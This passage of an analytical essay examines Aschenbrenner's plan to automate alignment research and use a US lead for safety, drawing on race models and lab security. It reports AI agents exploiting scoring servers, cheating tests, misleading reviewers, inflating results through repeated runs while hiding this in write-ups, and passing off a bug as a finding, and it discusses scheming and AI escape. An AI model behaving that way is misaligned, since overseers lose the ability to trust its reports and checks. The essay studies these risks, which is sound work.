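Rob Bensinger took these doubts much further in 2024. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of advanced AI. He doubts that a suitable system can exist. It would have to be limited enough to be safe, honest and not very inclined to act on its own, yet capable enough to make real progress on a problem that human researchers haven't solved. Bensinger thinks that at best a narrow range of ability meets both conditions, and possibly none does with the methods developers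 are likely to have.

If such a system existed, the developers would still have to recognize it. They would need to establish both that it was honest and that its solutions were correct, since an honest researcher can be wrong. Aschenbrenner relies on solutions being easier to evaluate than to generate. Bensinger accepts this only up to a point, and thinks answers in alignment are unusually hard to check.

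The checking would also have to be quick. To keep its lead, the US government in Aschenbrenner's scenario might have to decide within weeks, or perhaps months, when to trust a very unfamiliar system's claims about alignment. A pace of ten weeks per OOM fits that estimate. Engineers usually need years to learn how a new kind of machine fails, and this schedule would not allow that.

Bensinger's point about time depends on Aschenbrenner's forecast of a one-year intelligence explosion, and it weakens if progress is slower or if a government does stop for six months. His point about checking doesn't depend on the forecast, and later writers have developed it the most.

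### How good research could add up to a wrong answer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is fairly hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). He separates empirical alignment research, such as experiments on existing models, from conceptual research, such as arguments about how a future system would behave in situations nobody can test. He thinks people can judge empirical work about as well as they judge work in other sciences. He proposes automating that part first, then using a lot of good empirical work to help with the conceptual part. Carlsmith also distinguishes judging research by its content from trusting it because of the process that produced it. Developers could combine the two, so they wouldn't have to follow every argument themselves.

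Carlsmith thinks this has a real chance of working, but says it could fail if people can't evaluate the research well enough, the AI systems deliberately sabotage it, or the developers run out of time and computing power.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) argue that developers could become convinced that a dangerous system is safe even if the AI agents doing alignment research are not secretly working against them.

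Following Leike, they place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing a program that has to run, has a clear standard of success. On a fuzzy task, experts may reasonably disagree about whether the result is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment of the results is systematically wrong.

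Bowkis and colleagues think alignment has many of these, because nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. Researchers instead use honesty tests, or study small models they have deliberately misaligned, and then have to judge how much the results reveal about the real system. Even experiments that look crisp require such judgments, for example about which behaviors to look for. This weakens Carlsmith's proposal, because the empirical half of the research needs some of the same judgment as the conceptual half.

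Human researchers make these mistakes too. The AISI team expects them to be harder to find in AI-written research, mainly because of how developers train the agents. Training on human approval penalizes only the errors that reviewers notice, so the ones they miss remain. Agents also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. The agents will produce more research than people can read carefully, and some of it may eventually use arguments that no human can follow.

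The team's most original point is that studies can share an error that distorts the overall estimate of risk. Someone has to make that estimate from a large body of research before developers build the next generation of models. Suppose ten studies each find no sign that the next model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Together they make a very strong case if they are independent, but if they all assume the same wrong theory of how AI agents behave, that error undermines all ten.

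A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model is as likely to be scheming as not, and each study has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 20% chance if it is scheming. Ten reassuring results in a row cut the chance of scheming to about one in a million. But if there is also a 10% chance that the theory shared by the studies is false, in which case a scheming model is as likely to produce reassuring results as a safe one, the chance of scheming after the same ten results is about one in eleven. A hundred more studies of the same kind would hardly change that figure, even though no study contains a mistake in its own terms.

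In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists once widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 helped end that belief. But an alignment team that wrongly approves a dangerous system may not get a chance to correct the mistake, which is why Bowkis and colleagues say that agents must make these judgments well the first time.

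They ran no experiments, so they argue about what could happen but don't estimate how often it would. Some of the evidence they cite about existing models is already discouraging. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People caught those cases easily because it is clear whether a program works.

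### AI agents on weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026 Anthropic reported giving AI agents the problem that Aschenbrenner had worked on at OpenAI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked in isolated workspaces and shared their findings on a forum. Their task was to train a model with 4 billion parameters using only labels from a model with half a billion. The data recorded which of two chat responses people prefer, so the task resembles the reward modeling where OpenAI's methods had done worst. The agents were scored on the same measure, "performance gap recovered".

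Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents' methods were mostly simple, and the researchers could follow them. Checking them took far less time than inventing them would have, which supports Aschenbrenner's point about evaluation, at least for ideas at this level.

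The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. A remote server held the correct answers and returned only a score, but some agents worked out correct labels by changing a single answer, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose. On coding problems, where they were supposed to rely on the weak model's judgments, they ran the code to see whether it worked. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others.

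It is unclear how far the winning methods transfer. The best one also worked on new math and coding data, but another representative method worked on math and failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved performance by half a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from noise. The researchers suspect that they applied the method badly, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents started with.

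A more basic limit is that the score depended on known right answers, which developers won't have for a superhuman model. A method that worked everywhere would avoid this problem, since developers could find it on small models and then use it where they have no answers. But they would have to predict that it still works there, which is the kind of fuzzy judgment that worries the AISI team. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from coming up with ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game.

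### Ten measurable failures

A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of misconduct that already have public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model to misbehave less. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again, usually more than 150 times in all.

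The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking and 82% for deception, but only 26% for sycophancy. For each failure, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

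Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The researchers acknowledge this and don't treat it as a direct comparison. More surprisingly, starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them. An agent costs $4 an hour and a person costs $150, so a lab could afford to let the agents try nearly everything.

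In the part of the study closest to Aschenbrenner's plan, a weaker model tried to align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to correct all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of AI capability. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training.

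This is the best evidence so far that one generation of AI can do useful alignment work on the next, but it is a small step. The two models are close in ability, and both are well within what people can supervise. Anthropic had already given the early version some initial training with alignment-related data. The researchers measured only the ten failures they had set out to fix, and didn't test whether the improvement would last through a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks. Another version of the paper has a narrower and fairer title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

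The team found cheating less often here, in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. The agents, the reviewer and the model that confirmed the cheating afterwards were all copies of Opus 4.8. Copies of the same model may well have the same blind spots, so 2.4% is best read as a minimum.

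These results partly answer Bensinger, who thought there might be no systems that people can supervise and that are also good at alignment research. Such systems now exist for some alignment research, but Chen and colleagues give one reason this may not stay true as systems improve. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour. More serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and then each trial will take days too. They think alignment might keep improving but fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Aschenbrenner had the same worry in 2024.

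The plan also needs very large teams of AI agents, which may behave differently from a single agent. A study summarized on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

### Research without a quick score

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but added that it might fail completely. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was the intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The term is fair if an intern is someone whose work an experienced colleague has to check.

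The research group Epoch AI tested how much checking is necessary. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new way to improve a language model late in its training. Epoch measured the models against a good method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

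GPT-5.6 Sol got 35% of the published method's gains on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch adjusted for how much the model's method slowed training. The model also seems to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but fell short of the published method.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their own reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left them out. This comes close to one of the failures Aschenbrenner listed in 2024, an automated researcher falsifying an experimental result. Owen and Bye found the problem because people went through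 the submissions by hand, and the plan would leave no time for that.

Like Anthropic's experiments, this task had a score, so the agents at Epoch could measure whether their method worked. They also had far more chip time than the half-hour trials needed. A clear score was not enough, because they had to match a finished, published technique, while Anthropic's agents competed with ideas that people had drafted in a day. Success on a scored task seems to depend mostly on how many attempts that take little compute an agent can make and how good the known ideas already are.

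Epoch has also tested AI models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. These two models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that called for judgment.

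One mistake in that round is the kind Bowkis and colleagues fear. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled anyone who read only the conclusion.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tested six newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

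That preference matters more for alignment than the scores do. Fable 5.2's 82% suggests that the quality of the work is rising quickly, and models may soon pass Epoch's standard on many tasks. But a lab with millions of automated researchers would have to use AI systems to review most of their work. If the reviewers favor work that resembles their own, the errors they miss will be the ones all the copies share, and the lab will see broad agreement among its reviewers despite those errors.

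Success on tasks with a clear score shows that AI can take over a growing share of ordinary alignment work, such as reducing a known kind of misconduct. It is a much weaker sign that the same systems can tell which unknown kinds to look for, or when the evidence is good enough to build the next generation. Those decisions have no clear score, and Aschenbrenner's plan requires such a decision for every OOM.

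Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test such judgment before anyone depends on it. Researchers could check whether AI assistance helps beginners reach an expert's answers to questions they couldn't answer alone. They could give agents the notes from a finished research project too recent to be in the training data, and compare the agents' conclusions with the project's findings. Or one team could have agents hide errors in a large body of research while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This last test would give a lab a measured rate of errors that get past review, which it doesn't have now.

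## How is a national lead supposed to buy time for alignment?

Planting errors in a body of research and counting how many get past review could take a lab months. Aschenbrenner expects the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence to take a year or less, so a lab that wanted to run such tests properly would have to slow down while its rivals kept going. He argues that the United States should be far enough ahead of China to allow for the delay.

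### Why the speed is dangerous

Aschenbrenner thinks people could solve superalignment if AI advanced at an ordinary pace, because they would meet each new problem in a mild form and fix it before building the next model. In the superalignment essay of *Situational Awareness*, he gives several reasons why an intelligence explosion would take that opportunity away.

Alignment methods would stop working before anyone had replacements. Within a year, developers would go from systems that RLHF works on to systems that nobody can understand, and they would have very few chances to see a method fail and fix it.

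Failures would become more dangerous over the same months. A chatbot that says a bad word does little harm, but by the end of the intelligence explosion, a similar failure might be a superintelligence that has copied itself out of its data center and is hacking the military. The first failure anyone notices could therefore be a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner also suspects that AI research will be easier to automate than biology, which needs laboratory work. In that case, the explosion could begin before any model had caused a bioweapons scare, and governments would not get a warning that might have made them careful.

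The systems would also become strange. Automated researchers would make a decade or more's worth of changes to how models are designed and trained, so what developers learned about the safety of one year's systems might not apply to the next year's.

Officials and developers would have to make the most important decisions during this period, with startling new abilities appearing every week and almost no time to think. They might also start late. Aschenbrenner expects that by default people will go through "a few OOMs" before realizing what is happening. At the pace he forecasts, three OOMs would take about seven months.

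A slower intelligence explosion would reduce these dangers. The second essay of *Situational Awareness* describes a staged version of the forecast, in which automated researchers with some remaining weaknesses speed up progress about threefold for a year before the tenfold phase begins. Developers would then have at least a year to see their alignment methods fail on systems that people can still partly understand.

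### Spending the lead

Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" parts of it for safety. It could delay, and he mentions a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion and, elsewhere, a three-month delay before a training run whose safety tests look ambiguous. Or it could continue more slowly by moving a large share of its computing power from capabilities research to alignment research.

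Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would leave room for either, but a two-month lead would not, and even a narrow victory would leave the world near self-destruction. In the security essay of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that the lead has to be secure, since China could steal an automated researcher and use it to start its own intelligence explosion.

The lead also has to be national, because a company that stopped for three months on its own would lose its place to another American company long before China caught up. Aschenbrenner therefore says in the *Situational Awareness* essay on the government project that Western labs would have to coordinate to use any of the lead, which is one of his arguments for merging them.

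Besides alignment, Aschenbrenner wants to use some of the lead to build defenses against newly invented weapons and some to let human decision-makers keep up. If the labs reached AGI before they had secured their weights, they would have to choose between waiting for better security, which uses up the lead, and pressing on with models that China could steal. He also wants the lead for military reasons, and he thinks a few months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast. A government that agreed with him would hesitate to give up the last six months of its lead for any other purpose, which would leave it 18 months to use from a two-year lead and none from a two-month lead.

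### How many months does a lead buy?

Aschenbrenner doesn't calculate this, but his forecasts are specific enough for a rough answer. Five OOMs of algorithmic progress in a year is about 0.4 OOMs a month at a steady pace. The estimate assumes that China follows the same path at the same speed, a fixed number of months behind.

Before the intelligence explosion, when algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, a two-month lead is an advantage of about 20% in efficiency. Once both countries are in the explosion, the same two months amount to 0.8 orders of magnitude, or nearly sevenfold. A delay of the same length would therefore give up a much larger advantage, just when Aschenbrenner thinks the United States may need to slow down.

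If the United States had a two-month lead over China and paused for six months, it would end up four months behind. That gap is about 1.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs), so China's algorithms would be about 45 times as efficient as America's. In Aschenbrenner's terms, this is roughly a third of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. With a two-year lead, the same pause would leave the United States 18 months ahead.

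One pause may not be enough, since Aschenbrenner wants very high confidence in the alignment methods before each further order of magnitude (OOM). Three months of checking before each of five OOMs would use 15 months of the lead. Six months before each would use 30 months, longer than the two-year lead he hopes for. A two-month lead would allow only 12 days for each of the five OOMs.

Moving computing power to alignment uses up the lead more gradually. If a share *s* of the computing power goes to alignment, and capabilities research slows in proportion, the lead shrinks by *s* months every month, so a lead of *L* months lasts *L/s* months. If half the computing power goes to alignment, a two-year lead lasts 48 months and a two-month lead lasts four.

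The explosion also takes longer when capabilities research has less compute. With half the compute, it takes 24 months instead of 12, so a country that began two years ahead would still be a year ahead when it reached superintelligence. A country that began two months ahead would lose its lead after less than one OOM, with more than four remaining. In general, devoting a share *s* of compute to alignment throughout the explosion uses up 12*s*/(1 − *s*) months of lead.

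| Lead at the start | After a six-month pause | How long the lead lasts with half the computing power on alignment | Largest share that alignment can have for the whole explosion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 4 months behind | 4 months | One seventh |
| 6 months | Level | 12 months | One third |
| 12 months | 6 months ahead | 24 months | One half |
| 24 months | 18 months ahead | 48 months | Two thirds |

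OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power. Keeping that promise through an intelligence explosion would add three months, so a country with a two-month lead could not do it and still finish first. Aschenbrenner writes at one point that developers might have to give alignment "a large majority" of their computing power. Giving it three quarters would require a three-year lead.

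By the time a lead of *L* months runs out, alignment research has had the equivalent of *L* months of all the computing power, whether the country stopped capabilities work completely or divided its resources between capabilities and alignment. A complete stop gives researchers that time at once, but they can study only the systems they already have. Dividing resources lets them study each new generation as it appears, which matters if, as Aschenbrenner fears, alignment methods break as systems change.

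This arithmetic assumes steady progress, which Aschenbrenner doubts. He expects only a handful of large training runs during the year, or even just one or two, each adding several OOMs of improvements that researchers have saved up. A two-month lead might then give the US a whole generation of models that China lacks, or no extra models at all, depending on when the runs finish.

The assumption that capabilities research slows in proportion to its computing power is probably too pessimistic. If it kept 70% of its speed on half the computing power, a two-month lead would last nearly seven months instead of four. A pause would also lose less ground in a slower explosion. If progress ran at three times the normal pace instead of ten times, ending up four months behind would mean a gap of about threefold rather than 45-fold. China might also progress at a different speed, faster if it takes fewer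 precautions or slower if it lacks chips, and how far behind it actually is remains a separate question.

### Racing to the precipice

The arithmetic shows how much a leader would give up by being cautious, but not whether it would choose to do so. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out when a team that cares only about its own results would choose caution.

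In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

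Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can still win if it takes fewer precautions than the leader, by slightly more than Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting corners is worthwhile for the runner-up when the first figure is larger, which happens when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. So the leader takes as many precautions as it can without making the gamble attractive:

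leader's precautions = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

As Aschenbrenner would expect, the leader's safety is proportional to its lead, where the lead is measured relative to the advantage a team gets from dropping every precaution. Suppose that full precautions take 12 months and that enmity is at its maximum. A country with a two-year lead can take all of them, while one with a two-month lead takes only a sixth and has a five in six chance of causing a disaster. If enmity were half as great, the country with the two-month lead would take a third of the precautions, and the chance of disaster would fall to two in three.

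These figures are for a leader that acts rationally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the model, when enmity is at its maximum, any leader accepts a risk that high if its lead is less than nine tenths of what the runner-up could gain by dropping its precautions.

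Armstrong and colleagues assign the capabilities at random, from 0 up to a maximum μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. They then compare races in which teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's. The last case is less odd than it sounds, since a lab may know its resources well without knowing how hard the remaining problems are. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2, which means that skill can make twice as much difference as dropping all precautions:

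| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, mainly because the runner-up is likely to be closer. The average gap between first and second place is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and they are unlikely to win. Their main advice is still to encourage teams to merge, which fits Aschenbrenner's plan for the Western labs.

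"Racing to the Precipice" also advises reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or forming joint projects. Aschenbrenner treats a Chinese victory as a threat to the survival of freedom, so his value for enmity, *e*, is close to 1. Under the paper's formula, his view of China is one reason the United States would need such a long lead.

The most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about where they stand, because a leader that can't see a close rival doesn't cut precautions in response. Knowing its position makes a leader that is far ahead more careful, but most leaders are not that far ahead. In a race with two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, this knowledge makes the winner more careful only a quarter of the time. This complicates Aschenbrenner's plan, because a government will not use its lead for alignment unless it knows it has one.

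### Later models

Economists and other researchers have since varied the assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that can each race or observe a moratorium. A winner that raced has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe and the laggard races, the payoffs imply that the frontrunner should hold back only when doing so means giving up less than 15% of its chance of winning. If losing is half as bad, that limit rises to about 26%. This is a stricter version of Aschenbrenner's point, since a country would need a lead big enough to stop and still be almost as likely to win.

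The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrate a race in which neither side has a lead. Two players who are always careful can expect 59 points each. A player who is always careful against a reckless opponent expects 5.4, while the reckless one gets 121.6 if no disaster happens. Mutual caution is stable only if recklessness brings at least a 51.5% chance of disaster. Below that, recklessness is the only stable outcome for players who choose one policy and stick to it. The payoffs were chosen for the experiment, so we can learn little about real countries from the threshold. But the example does make Aschenbrenner's worry about a two-month lead concrete, because a country can see that the race is dangerous and still do worse by being careful alone. The experiment's main finding was that players cut corners when they fell behind.

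In the 2013 model, each team chooses its precautions once, so time plays no part. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) comes closer to the idea of using a lead to gain time for alignment. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. When the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that ends the game, and the risk grows with how far above it the firm is.

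In one possible pattern of play, called pacing, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. A selfish leader may therefore pause voluntarily, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument. But it first goes past the point known to be safe, and its pause can last no longer than its lead.

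*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes Fudenberg and Koh's results for a race of this kind. Firms can race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but permanent racing isn't stable if the risk is high. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The 2013 finding that ignorance is safer concerns a different decision, in which teams set their precautions once and can't react to a close rival. A leader that wants to pause has to know when the rival is catching up, and secrecy hides this.

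Aschenbrenner wants American labs to be far more secretive, and a Chinese government effort would presumably be secretive too. The United States might then have a long lead but be afraid to use it for alignment work, because it couldn't tell how far behind China was. Good intelligence about China's progress would matter almost as much as the lead.

### The narrow window

In the 2013 model, a team that takes every precaution always succeeds. Nobody knows of precautions that would guarantee success with superintelligence, so a country could spend a long lead entirely on alignment and still fail. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in a 2024 analysis of the essays. He thinks Aschenbrenner's strategy is relatively safe only in "a narrow window" of cases, where extra time near the end turns failure into success and the leader is confident enough of its lead to take that time.

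The lead helps only if solving alignment requires the extra time it provides and can be finished within that time. If alignment is easy enough to solve without the extra months, the United States will have raced for a large lead it did not need and probably taken on other risks to get it. If alignment is too hard to solve in the time available, the United States fails even with the lead.

Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to make algorithmic progress ten times faster. If they did the same for alignment, a two-month lead spent entirely on it would produce about 20 months of progress at today's pace, and a two-year lead would produce 20 years. The longer lead would then decide the outcome only if the remaining problem needed roughly two to twenty years of work by people. Both ends of that range are too high if alignment is harder to automate than capabilities, as Aschenbrenner fears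 it may be. Bensinger, who wants an international halt, thinks the problem needs far more work than that. Mowshowitz summarizes Bensinger's view as being that the margins Aschenbrenner wants are the wrong order of magnitude.

If developers had little time and no alignment solution in hand, Mowshowitz put their chance of finding one at about 10%. With a large lead, very large resources and several extra years, he put it at about 40%. He warned that the numbers were tentative, that he had not made them consistent, and that people he respected would say less than 1% or something very high. Taken at face value, his estimates imply that the lead turns failure into success in about 30% of cases and is unnecessary or insufficient in the other 70%.

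That window isn't especially narrow. Quadrupling the chance of success would be very valuable if racing for the lead had no downsides, and even a pessimist like Mowshowitz might then want the lead. His case against the strategy therefore depends much less on the size of the window than on the downsides of the race and on whether anyone would use the extra time well.

Mowshowitz doubts that developers would use the lead well. They won't know which model is the first truly dangerous one, and he thinks they can probably pause only once, so they would have to choose the right moment and then solve the problem during the pause. If they stopped too early, they would be studying systems unlike the ones that matter, and stopping too late would be fatal. Aschenbrenner predicts that people will be a few orders of magnitude into the intelligence explosion before they notice, which would make a late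 stop more likely.

Mowshowitz also notes that Aschenbrenner assumes a month of alignment work near the end is worth far more than a month now, because millions of automated researchers will be available by then. Mowshowitz agrees that better AI systems and more computing power would help, and he guesses there is a 60% chance that a solution, if one exists, requires time near the end. But he is "deeply skeptical" that handing the work to AI would let developers skip the hard parts, and he says a government project should spend money on superalignment from the start instead of saving its resources for the last months.

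### Where the two men disagree

Aschenbrenner read a draft of Mowshowitz's analysis and discussed it with him, and Mowshowitz reported that their positions were much closer than he had thought. Aschenbrenner rejected the reading of his essays that only the race matters and the United States should do anything to win it. According to Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, that a close race to it would almost certainly end badly, and that a rival getting there first would also be very bad. Aschenbrenner therefore thinks the United States needs enough of a lead to avoid a close race, and that the government has to take at least partial control of the labs to get it.

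According to Mowshowitz, the essays also contained the idea that humanity avoids catastrophe as long as a fixed set of things don't go wrong, but Aschenbrenner no longer held that view. The change affects how much a lead helps. If developers face a known list of failures, they can work through it during a six-month pause and know when they have finished. Mowshowitz thinks a good outcome needs many things to go right, including some that alignment research doesn't cover, such as how things turn out if AI systems outcompete people and gradually acquire most of the world's resources. A pause gives developers time to work on such problems, but they would have no clear way to tell when they were done.

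Mowshowitz says he and Aschenbrenner still disagree on two points, and that either of them would change many of his conclusions if he changed his mind about them. One is how hard alignment is. Aschenbrenner treats it as a difficult engineering problem that researchers can get through by adding side constraints. Mowshowitz gives about a 20% chance that it is an ordinary engineering problem, and 5% that side constraints people can understand would be enough for a superintelligence. He expects that developers will have to get it right on the first try.

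The other question is whether there are better options. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty with China would be hopelessly unstable until the United States had clearly won, while Mowshowitz thinks an agreement has a reasonable chance. Mowshowitz writes that if he came to share Aschenbrenner's pessimism about alternatives while remaining pessimistic about alignment, he would largely despair and look for the least bad option. He would be thrilled to take Aschenbrenner's plan if he thought it had a 90% chance of solving alignment and the problems that follow from it, and he would accept substantially lower odds.

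## Does the United States have a long enough lead, and can it protect it?

Mowshowitz and Aschenbrenner were debating how to use a lead that the United States may not have. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought American labs were well ahead of Chinese ones. He expected them to be years ahead later in the decade if they kept their secrets, which he did not think they would do.

### What China could steal

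In the security essay of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner asks the labs to protect their model weights and their "algorithmic secrets", the methods for making the next model. He thinks stealing GPT-4's weights would do China little good without the methods behind them. The weights of an automated AI researcher would be far more useful, even to a country whose labs were far behind. After such a theft, the American government would be racing a rival that might skip every precaution, and it would lose whatever time it had set aside for alignment.

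Aschenbrenner thought the methods needed protection immediately because the labs were already working out what would come after training on internet text. He estimated that keeping them secret could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, while US export controls on chips might triple China's computing costs. Thousands of people at the labs knew the most important methods, and some talked about them at parties in San Francisco. Without better security, he wrote, the key breakthroughs would leak to China "in the next 12-24 months", so by mid-2026 at the latest.

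Aschenbrenner takes his example of successful secrecy from the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite incorrectly and had no published figure to check his result against. The German program turned to heavy water instead, a mistake that he believes doomed it.

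The breakthrough Aschenbrenner was worried about did reach China quickly, though probably not through spies. He expected the next advance to come from reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and the former did produce OpenAI's o1. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts DeepSeek's R1 only 130 days behind the first American model with the same score. OpenAI had kept most of o1's training secret, but unlike Fermi it was selling a product, and anyone who used it could see that the approach worked.

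### The RAND levels

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. The report sorts defenses into five levels by the strongest attacker each level should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Resources RAND assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
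| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Google DeepMind rated its own security at 0 on a scale of 0 to 4, equivalent to level 1 on RAND's scale. Aschenbrenner thought its security was perhaps the best of any lab's. In his view, holding off North Korea would take RAND's level 4, and even level 5 would offer only a chance against China.

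To have a chance of protecting the lead, Aschenbrenner wrote, a lab would need data centers with no connection to outside networks and guards like those at the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in SCIFs (secure rooms for classified information), under constant monitoring and with less freedom to quit. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency would regularly try to break in to test the defenses. The same rules would cover the computers that run the finished model, because they also hold its weights. A company would find this hard to accept, because customers couldn't reach a chatbot running on isolated computers.

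Aschenbrenner's claim that only a government project can provide this security rests partly on one unnamed expert. The expert estimated that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it would probably succeed even against an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something like a government project could cut the risk below 10%. Governments can vet staff, prosecute leakers and use what their own spies know. But spies steal from governments too, and Aschenbrenner's list of espionage successes includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

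Aschenbrenner concedes that companies could do much more on their own, and points to trading firms that protect secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. The case for government help at security level 5 is strong, but the government wouldn't have to run the research to provide it. The NSA could test a private lab's defenses without deciding what the lab builds.

### Lab security since the essays

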